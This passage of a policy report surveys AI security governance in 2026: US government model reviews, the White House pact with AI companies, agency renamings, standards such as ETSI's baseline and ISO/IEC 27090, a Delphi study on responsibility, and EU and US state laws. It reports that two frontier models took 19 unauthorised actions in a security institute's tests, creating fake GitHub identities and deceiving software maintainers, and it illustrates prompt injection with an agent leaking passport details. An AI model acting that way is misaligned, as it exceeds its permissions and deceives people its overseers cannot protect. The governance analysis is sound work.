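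The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, and asking NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Restrictions on outside work keep these centres from depending on AI developers for money, but they still depend on the government, and several already work with the agencies whose judgments they would check. The proposal would make technical errors easier to catch but wouldn't give the public a fully independent opinion.

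The word "voluntary" also understates the government's power. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Washington intervened twice within five weeks in mid-2026 to restrict or delay models over fears of cyberattack. The first case concerned Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and the second OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, but doesn't explain which legal power the administration used. Developers that remember these cases may feel they can't safely refuse a voluntary review. A map should record the cases as evidence that the government can stop a release in practice, and mark the legal basis as unclear.

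The pact came on 29 September, after President Trump met executives including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agree to have strong internal controls, fix problems promptly and work with outside auditors, who would check that the controls work and that models don't hack into other systems. TechSpot found no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. Companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

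Trump promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. A few days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Daws (2026) says in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force will carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six developers, which is probably the September pact under another name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a body to write and oversee their own safety and security standards. Such a body could turn vague promises into requirements that an auditor can test, but the companies would still be judging their own compliance.

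The pact adds little to a map of responsibilities for now. The promise is public, so journalists and customers can hold a company to it, and companies may take a promise to a president seriously. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

### What agencies are rewarded for

Public bodies have no AI products to sell, but they do have interests that affect what they work on and what they publish.

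National technical authorities protect the state's own systems first. The NSA's centre serves national security systems and military suppliers, and CISA has its strongest power over federal agencies. Executive Order 14409 has the same priorities. It first orders protection for national security, military and civilian federal systems, then provides help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is reasonable, since a government is responsible for its own networks, but advice written for a defence contractor can be far too demanding for a small hospital.

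NSA also wants to use the models it helps to assess. Defense One (2026) reports that NSA official Kosiba spoke of many conversations with frontier developers but didn't say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or letting a model test classified networks for weaknesses. An agency that is adviser, assessor and customer has reason both to learn about a model's flaws and to stay on friendly terms with its developer.

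Every body that relies on voluntary access has a similar problem, because a developer that feels unfairly treated can stop cooperating. This could make an agency reluctant to embarrass a company, although there is evidence that agencies with access sometimes disclose damaging findings anyway. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and deceived people who maintain real software.

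The episode also reflected badly on the institute, which had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards for the tests. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Government testers can cause the kind of harm they are testing for, so a map of responsibilities should list them among the organisations that need to contain agents.

Political direction is easiest to see in name changes. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed its public purpose more than its technical research. The institute continued to work on frontier models, and much of its October 2026 document, which covers risks that arise while a company is still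 developing a model, would have fitted under the old name.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new mandate emphasised national security risks, American competitiveness and opposition to burdensome foreign rules. Testing continued under renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and three more companies joined. A more serious loss came in January 2025, when Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards protecting AI from attack. That shift may have helped AI security in the strict sense.

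The latest renaming followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) cites the order as the reason for changes to NASA's pages. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The documents that followed continue the earlier work. NIST's November draft, for instance, keeps the existing scheme for classifying attacks and adds more on agents.

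This renaming matters more than the others to anyone counting publications, though, because a search for "AI security" can now miss new American guidance that uses only "SI". Agencies have also put the new term on old pages, so its presence doesn't show when a page was first published. NASA's page, for example, dates from May 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, still used "AI" in November 2026, so a search needs both terms.

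Budgets limit what agencies can do. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. Executive Order 14409 then gave it new directives to write and a role in both designing the review framework and running a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order provides no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse, and the Treasury, which leads it, didn't specifically request funds for 2027. Until there is evidence that the clearinghouse is distributing fixes, a map should show this work as assigned but not as done.

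CISA's position in the administration is uncertain too. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and that experts expect its absence to make work with infrastructure operators harder. But CISA still contributes technical advice. It co-wrote the October guidance less than two weeks after Trump announced the task force.

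### Is voluntary advice enough?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary advice. The October guidance appeared about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and it anticipates that new technical solutions will keep changing how developers carry it out. A law that prescribed one way of isolating agents could be out of date before it took effect. Advice is also easier to correct, which matters while governments are still learning about the field. If CAISSI recommends a control that doesn't work, it can publish a correction without asking Congress to amend a statute.

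Voluntary cooperation is also valuable. Developers can give testers models with reduced safeguards, explain how their systems work and admit to mistakes. They might share less with a regulator that could use the same information to fine them. But voluntary cooperation can fail when it matters most, because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay away. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review framework could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or 30 days is too short.

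The summer's incidents show that others besides the developer bear some of the risk. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents. A developer that weighs only its own costs will probably spend less on containment than its potential victims would want. The incidents don't by themselves prove that voluntary guidance failed, because the April 2026 document mainly addressed organisations that use agents, and the detailed advice for laboratories that test them came only in October.

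Some of the pressure for binding rules now comes from people who disagree on many other issues. In October, Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require developers, the services that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI may find such rules easier to meet than a small competitor would, and extending them to deployers and users would spread the burden beyond companies like OpenAI. Even so, support from one of the largest developers makes it harder to argue that security requirements would be unworkable.

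More regulation would not necessarily be better. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts named fragmented regulation and poor data sharing among the main problems for defenders who use AI, and it lists harmonising existing requirements as one of 16 policy options. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calling the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" that officials are devising in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger regulation, also condemns the secrecy. Both have a point, because when the framework is unpublished and interventions are unexplained, companies can't predict what the government will do and the public can't tell whether it is protected.

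The case for legally requiring companies to act is strongest for a few tasks they may have a reason to avoid, such as telling victims what an agent did to their systems, reporting serious incidents to the government and letting in testers they didn't choose. A law requiring these tasks would not need to specify how to build a test environment, so it would go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules. Advice is better for the technical detail because it can change as quickly as the models do.

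## Standards bodies, non-profits and industry coalitions: turning findings into common rules

Government advice on AI security carries more weight once a standards body turns it into requirements that people can write into contracts or laws. Before then, non-profits and industry coalitions do much of the work of collecting attacks, giving them common names and recommending defences. These bodies therefore have considerable influence over which research findings companies eventually have to act on.

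### From a finding to a requirement

A finding usually starts as a research paper or an incident. If it seems important, someone adds it to a shared catalogue, such as OWASP's lists or MITRE's ATLAS. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe ATLAS as drawing on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams. An entry gives the attack a name, so that testers and suppliers mean the same thing when they discuss it. An agency or a company then writes guidance on preventing the attack. A standards committee turns the guidance into numbered requirements, circulates a draft for comment and puts it to a vote. Finally, a customer writes the standard into a contract, or a law refers to it.

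Findings about data poisoning have mostly become common rules. To address the threat, the European Standard on baseline requirements, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), requires developers to record where their public training data came from. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time the developer obtained the data. If someone later reports that an attacker altered a web page on a certain day, the developer can check whether the altered version is in the training set.

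ETSI's standard covers prompt injection less fully. Its introduction lists the indirect form as a risk, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples, all older attacks. Developers must still design systems to withstand attack and give them only the permissions they need, which would limit the damage from an injected instruction. But a company could arguably meet the standard without testing for prompt injection.

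### How Britain's code became a European standard

The ETSI standard is a good case to trace because most of the earlier versions are public.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The NCSC and its partners publish guidelines for secure AI development |
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | The UK government consults on a draft code with 12 principles |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the code, now with 13 principles |
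| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification based on it |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies comment and vote |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the European Standard |

The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Some wanted mandatory requirements, but the government declined, citing the support for its own plan.

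Asked whether the code gave enough detail, 45% of respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. The UK government called this a majority in favour, although 45% is less than half, and used it as one reason not to add more detailed provisions. It commissioned an implementation guide instead, which was a sensible response to the complaint but left the requirements as general as before.

The provisions in ETSI's final standard are nearly identical to those in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). ETSI added notes on how its roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act, and dropped Microsoft and Deloitte documents from the lists of sources. It also kept some odd wording through three months of comments and voting. The standard still refers to "the voluntary Code", although it is no longer that code, and defines "affected entities" as people and technologies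 "not directly affected" by AI systems.

The UK government promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the code to match the ETSI text. In January 2026, techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected the update "soon", but in May the code's page still showed no update.

For now, ETSI's standard is most likely to become binding through contracts. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written for DSIT, Hall suggests that organisations refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements. Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation linked to its edition of the standard.

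### Who decides, and how long it takes

Formal standards bodies approve documents by a vote of their national members. Non-profits and industry coalitions can publish as soon as their own editors or boards agree, but their documents carry less authority.

| Body | Who decides on the text | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | A technical committee drafts, and national standards bodies vote on European Standards | Ten months from the UK code to adoption |
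| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | Expert committees draft, and national bodies vote | About four years for ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI |
| CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for Europe | A joint committee drafts, and national bodies from 34 countries comment and usually vote | Just over two years planned for prEN 18282, on AI cybersecurity |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, working with industry and government | Can add an entry without a national vote |
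| OWASP's generative AI project | Contributors under project leaders | Can publish a new list without a national vote |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Company experts write, and a governing board approves | Can publish once the board agrees |
| SL5 Task Force | A core team drafts with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists | One year from founding to first draft |

How these bodies raise money affects who can use their work. ETSI depends mainly on its members' fees and gives its standards away. ISO and IEC sell theirs, and Germany's standards body charged at least €233.60 for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090. That price is trivial for a bank but may matter to a small company that needs a dozen standards. MITRE, OWASP and CoSAI publish free of charge, and CoSAI's member companies supply most of the expert time.

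European standards take six years on average, and in October the European Commission proposed cutting this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If national bodies respond well to a draft at the comment stage, the committee can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. This gets a standard out sooner, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults until that edition appears.

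### The standards that were unfinished in 2023

Three of the drafts that the Belfast team listed as unfinished have since moved on.

| Draft in the Belfast list | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, threats to AI systems | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| CEN-CENELEC item JT021029, AI-specific vulnerabilities | Now prEN 18282, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| CEN-CENELEC item JT021024, AI risk management | Apparently now prEN 18228, sent out for comment in May 2026 |

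The ISO/IEC (2026) standard applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, work on the standard began in 2022, and it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. The commentary notes that the standard largely omits accidents and insiders. Omitting accidents fits the change in its title from "threats and failures" to "threats and compromises", which is closer to the strict definition of AI security. Omitting insiders is harder to justify, because an employee who copies a model's weights is an attacker.

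The second draft, which had a different name in the Belfast list, is now CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The clearest proof that they are the same item is a German record, DIN (2026). The committee was due to send the draft out for comment by August 2025 but did not do so until May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft supports the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit data poisoning and four other types of weakness. It spends about one page on threats specific to generative AI.

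CEN and CENELEC also exclude conventional computer security from the draft's scope. A thief who steals a model by breaking into an ordinary server would probably exploit a weakness that other standards have to cover. Someone using prEN 18282 to map responsibilities would need to include those standards too, or it could appear that no one is responsible for preventing model theft.

### A standard for the strongest attackers

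Under ETSI's baseline, developers should put "proportionate" protections around confidential model weights, but the baseline gives little detail about what those should be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is far more specific. It is named after Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 RAND report, and is meant to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

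The draft would keep the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. For example, copying one terabyte of weights over a link that carries one megabit a second would take about three months. The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. They also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

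The task force wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to add. This first version focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. Companies don't have to adopt the draft, which is still preliminary, and its existence isn't evidence that any of them has reached Level 5.

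### China's separate system

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is part of a system in which Chinese companies and research institutes help draft documents but the state sets the direction. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues list it under CESI, the institute that runs its secretariat, and mention only a white paper on AI security standardisation. In February 2024, shortly after their cut-off, TC260 issued a more important document, the basic security requirements for generative AI services, which providers use to assess a service before registering it with China's internet regulator.

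TC260's requirements cover prohibited content as well as attacks on models. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translated title doesn't reliably show whether a document belongs on a map of AI security. A map should list TC260's documents under their own heading and classify each requirement separately, because counting whole documents would mix censorship rules with protection against attack.

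### Are these bodies neutral?

ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments. Not every member can take part in drafting a standard, which takes months of meetings. A large company can pay someone to attend them, but a charity or small firm often can't. When it announced its technical specification, ETSI (2025) said the committee behind it included international organisations, government bodies and security experts, but didn't give the share of each.

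Some other processes have published more about who took part.

| Process | Participants |
|---|---|
| UK consultation on the draft code | 123 responses, 68% from organisations. Of the organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe |
| CoSAI's review of security frameworks | 16 named people, 15 of them from nine companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google and IBM |
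| SL5 draft | 19 people acknowledged so far, including four from Anthropic, two from Irregular and one from OpenAI |

Organisations elsewhere in Europe therefore had little part in the consultation on a text that became a European Standard, although their national bodies later voted on it. Neither of the other two lists names a serving government official. However, the SL5 list is unfinished and includes only people who wanted to be named, and the task force says government specialists also took part.

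Defenders of the system reply that the companies have the expertise. This argument is strong in the case of SL5, since outsiders know little about how the leading laboratories train and store their models. Defenders also point out that no single company can force a text through a vote of national bodies. That is true of ETSI, but the history of its standard suggests that whoever writes the first draft has more influence than those who vote on the final text.

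In this case the first draft came from a government, and ETSI's members don't seem to have weakened it. The UK code already treated independent testing as a recommendation and dealt with cloud companies only through their customers' contracts. Companies may have influenced those choices earlier, but the published summary of the consultation groups comments by theme, so readers can't tell who asked for what.

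Comparing successive drafts is therefore a better test for capture than counting seats. If a requirement has become a recommendation, the next step is to find out who proposed the change and whether it saves them money. This requires access to the drafts and comments. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the European bodies write AI standards. Until such records are public, it is safer to call these bodies open to those who can afford to take part than to call them neutral.

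### An industry coalition reviews the frameworks

CoSAI is an industry project hosted by OASIS, a standards organisation. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) is a review of other bodies' work, not a standard. It describes the field as of July 2025, when the governing board approved the review.

| Framework | What CoSAI values | What CoSAI finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk frameworks | Systematic identification of risks | Practical steps to reduce them |
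| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed record of attack techniques | Defensive measures |
| OWASP's list for language models | Advice that teams can use at once | Other kinds of AI, and links to company-wide risk management |
| Amazon's scoping matrix | Help in dividing responsibilities | Technical detail |
| MIT's AI Risk Repository | More than 1,000 catalogued risks | Guidance for defenders |

CoSAI's main complaint is that security teams know what can go wrong but have to improvise their defences. They also waste time reconciling different names for similar things. CoSAI wants frameworks to converge, with common terms and standard tests.

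Some criticisms in CoSAI's review go too far. ETSI cites a page of mitigations in MITRE ATLAS, so the catalogue does cover defence, even if it lacks detail. CoSAI also says existing frameworks miss the fact that models process untrusted input as both data and instructions, yet it praises OWASP for helping organisations deal with prompt injection, which exploits this weakness. The review argues that companies urgently need AI security products, and several of its contributors work for firms that sell them. Its complaint about missing practical advice is still credible because researchers who don't sell such products have reached a similar conclusion.

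*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reduced 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents to 258, or about 30 original recommendations for each one that remained. The ratio is only a rough measure of repetition, because the documents cover governance, safety and privacy as well as security, and the merging required judgement. Crichton and colleagues also report that recommendations sometimes conflict and often lack the detail organisations need to carry them out.

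### How overlap hides missing tasks

A lot of guidance can look complete even when most of it covers the same few subjects. The sources ETSI lists under each of its 13 principles roughly show where existing work is concentrated.

| Principle | Sources listed |
|---|---|
| Design the system for security | 12 |
| Evaluate threats and manage risks | 10 |
| Monitor the system's behaviour | 9 |
| Secure the supply chain | 4 |
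| Maintain updates and patches | 1 |
| Communicate with users and affected entities | 0 |
| Dispose of data and models properly | 0 |

The only source ETSI lists for patching is the UK data protection regulator's 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI. ETSI says its lists aren't exhaustive, so guidance may still exist on topics with no listed sources, but those topics are the first place to look for gaps. The UK's 2024 draft also left out disposal, even though it had dozens of earlier documents to build on. The government added it after the consultation.

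To find such omissions, anyone mapping responsibilities can list security tasks in rows and frameworks in columns, then look for rows with few entries. They also need to check how specific each entry is, because "establish a process" and "delete the training data" shouldn't count as equal coverage of the same task.

Anyone counting the entries has to merge copies first. The UK code, ETSI's specification, the European Standard and its Estonian and Slovenian editions repeat one text, so they count as one source rather than five. Shared mistakes, such as the stray reference to "the voluntary Code", are the best evidence of copying. Reference lists also show where one document draws on another. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange, a collection of security advice, under ten of its 13 principles, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

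Some links between documents show up only in the names of the people involved. The UK government commissioned its implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, who also co-leads OWASP's list for language models, and then sent the guide to ETSI. Irregular's staff contributed to both the SL5 draft and Gekker and colleagues' research agenda. Such overlaps are normal in a small field and don't make the advice wrong, but anyone mapping responsibilities should treat the documents as related unless each contains its own evidence, such as a new test or a different set of incidents.

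Copying existing rules can help companies, which would rather follow one set than several. A vote by national bodies also shows that many countries find a text acceptable. It doesn't show that its measures stop attacks, so a map should record the vote and any test results separately.

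## Assigning responsibility for each security task

Standards and guidance describe the tasks needed to keep an AI system secure, but they often don't specify which organisation should do them. A responsibility matrix settles this for each task, with security tasks as rows and actors as columns. Each cell records whether the actor can do the task, whether it has to, and whether anyone has shown that it does.

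### What goes in a cell

Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability, obligation and causal influence, which can lie with different organisations. Suppose a criminal emails hidden instructions to a travel company's AI agent, and the agent sends back customers' passport details. The criminal caused the harm, but the travel company contributed by letting the agent open every customer's file. The developer of the underlying model is best able to make it resist such instructions. Data protection law puts the obligation to keep the files safe mainly on the travel company.

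Causal influence is the hardest of the three to use. CSET's *Securing AI*, an older paper from Georgetown University, asks who is to blame if someone tricks a self-driving car into oncoming traffic. Candidates include the attacker, a developer who knew about the attack and didn't fix the flaw, and the researcher who invented the technique. All of them contributed, but that doesn't settle who should have prevented the crash. In a matrix, causal influence works best as a note beside each row stating whose failure would let the attack succeed, so that the cells can hold three marks that someone can check.

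| Mark | Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Does the actor control what has to change, and have people who know how to change it? | The system's design, a contract, or the actor's own technical documents | Its size or reputation |
| Obliged | Could someone fine or sue the actor today for not doing the task? | An article of law with its start date, or a contract clause | Guidance, or an expert's opinion |
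| Doing | Has anyone outside the actor checked? | A published fix, or an audit that sets out its evidence | A policy or press release |

Each mark needs its own source and date. An actor can partly meet a test. Some of the companies interviewed for DSIT recognised the risks of their AI but lacked the expertise to assess them. Such a company would get at most a partial "able", even for a system it controls. A public promise, such as the one AI companies made to President Trump in September, should be noted separately because there is no penalty for breaking it.

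The columns of the responsibility matrix list actors by role. *Mapping and Understanding the AI Governance Ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella) notes that AI laws already define roles such as developer, deployer, integrator and distributor, and that many more people take part in practice. An integrator might, for example, connect a model to a client's email. A matrix with 20 columns is hard to use, so it makes sense to add an actor only if it has a duty of its own or controls something that no other actor does. An organisation with two roles needs two columns, since the duties may differ.

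Naming a company in a column can still leave it unclear who inside the company is responsible. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious about tackling*, Vintz describes data scientists who own the models, engineers who run them, a product team that builds them into services and lawyers who handle compliance. Security staff then have to protect a system they neither designed nor fully control. Tenable sells security products, so Vintz has a reason to stress the problem, but it is easy to address by adding a job title to the cell beside the company's name.

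### What the experts in the Delphi study said

Saeri and colleagues' survey is the largest attempt to find out who should be responsible for AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The survey had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

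The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. For each, experts estimated how severe the harm might be over five years. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven types of actor were and how responsible each was for addressing the risk. The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and people whom AI affects indirectly. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 103 of them claimed expertise in AI security.

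Across most risks, general-purpose developers and governance actors received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5, while affected people received 2 to 3. Users and affected people were rated 4 to 5 for vulnerability on almost every risk, and general-purpose developers were typically rated 3 to 4. The panel mostly rated infrastructure providers 2 for vulnerability, but AI security was one of the few risks where it thought they were more vulnerable.

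The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These probabilities are averages of the panel's beliefs, and the study warns against reading them as real-world frequencies.

The AI security row covers weaknesses in AI systems, development tools and hardware that attackers can exploit. *AI risk ownership and the developer accountability gap*, by NHI Mgmt Group, reports that developers got primary responsibility in this row with full consensus, while users scored far lower. It relies on another firm's summary of the study, but comments in the study's supplements are consistent with this account. One expert complained that the consensus holding model developers primarily responsible "doesn't reflect reality".

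That expert argued that the weakness lies in the whole AI system, so whoever deploys the system should manage its security. Another expert partly supported this, saying that a language model treats an administrator's prompts like anyone else's, so protection has to come from safeguards around the model, which make mistakes. A developer that sells a finished assistant can build such safeguards itself, but if it sells only access to a model, the customer controls many of them.

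The experts also disagreed about users. Their median rating was that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. One participant accepted that users often suffer the harm, but said that developers and deployers are the ones exposed to the attack. The distinction matters for a matrix because the person harmed may be unable to prevent the attack.

### What expert opinion cannot show

The study defines three parts of responsibility but asked experts for a single rating covering all three. A 5 could mean that an actor can fix the problem, ought to fix it or caused it, so we can't use the ratings to mark ability and obligation separately. We also can't use them to identify who has a legal duty today, because "obligation" in the survey meant what an actor should do. The experts also didn't rate who was doing the work.

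The AI security row is also too broad for assigning tasks. It groups stolen weights, poisoned data, faulty hardware and hijacked agents, although different organisations are best placed to deal with each. The infrastructure provider category has a similar problem because it combines companies that supply data with those that supply computing.

More than two thirds of the participants who gave their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations. About 5% worked in government and 4% at frontier AI companies, the two groups to which the panel assigned the most responsibility. A panel of developers might have given different answers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and a bank that uses AI could benefit if the duties fell on developers instead. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or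 reported the data, and there is no sign that it did.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* includes an "Actor Responsibility Matrix" that uses ticks to mark expert consensus, but the study gives two definitions of consensus. The main text requires at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly, while a supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%. The matrix is a useful record of whom experts expect to act, but a matrix for assigning work needs evidence from other sources for every cell.

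More surveys wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which is about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues point out that disputes about responsibility, such as how far back along a supply chain liability should reach, are largely about values, while those about vulnerability are largely factual. The study's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. That may well be right, but it rests on an argument about incentives, and the survey had no question about which measures would work.

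### Legal duties and when they start

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that most frameworks for governing AI are voluntary or consist of broad principles. A few laws impose security duties, but their start dates are easy to get wrong.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main security duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
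| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system resist poisoning, evasion and other attacks | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws, then also design securely, supply updates and accept reports | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |
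| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish how they secure unreleased weights, and report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 15 is the AI Act's most detailed rule on attacks, but nobody has to comply with it yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Once the cybersecurity standard has been through the same process, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements.

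In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gained time. The delay gives companies a chance to see the standards before they have to comply, but it also leaves people without the law's protection for longer while the systems concerned are already in use.

The rule's scope is also narrow. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. An agent that answers a travel company's email isn't on the list, even if it can open every customer's file. Whether Article 15 applies depends on a system's purpose, so an agent that does routine work with dangerous permissions can fall outside it.

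Lawyers also disagree about whether the article requires organisational measures, such as rules on who may approve a change to the training data. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, cites one group of researchers who think the article leaves this open, and another who believe that companies need both organisational and technical measures. The question matters because technical defences do little against an employee whom the company should never have given access.

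The security duty in Article 15 belongs to the provider, usually the company that built the system, but a customer that substantially modifies a system can become its provider. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a customer can also become the provider by selling the system under its own brand or putting it to a high-risk use.

Article 55 already applies to the developers of the largest models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, and the Commission's July 2025 code of practice explains in more detail what that means. Developers that sign the code agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and to report a serious breach such as the theft of weights, normally within five days. Signing is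 voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. The Commission treats the code as comparable to a standard. According to the European Parliament, though, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't single out AI. It covers products such as phone apps, along with the remote computing they depend on. Since September, according to the dates in the law as adopted, a company that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and inform affected users. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that customers rent purely as an online service, so a developer may have these duties for its chatbot app but not for the same model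 when another company builds on it.

The American state laws mostly require large developers to describe their security and report failures. California's law applies its strictest rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But the law's list of reportable incidents includes the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy who copied a model without causing either would not trigger a report under that provision.

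### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has considered several ways of assigning responsibility. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers for harm caused by defective AI systems. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Hawley and Senator Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced AI submit to a government testing programme before release. Opponents fear such bills would slow American companies and favour firms that can afford lawyers.

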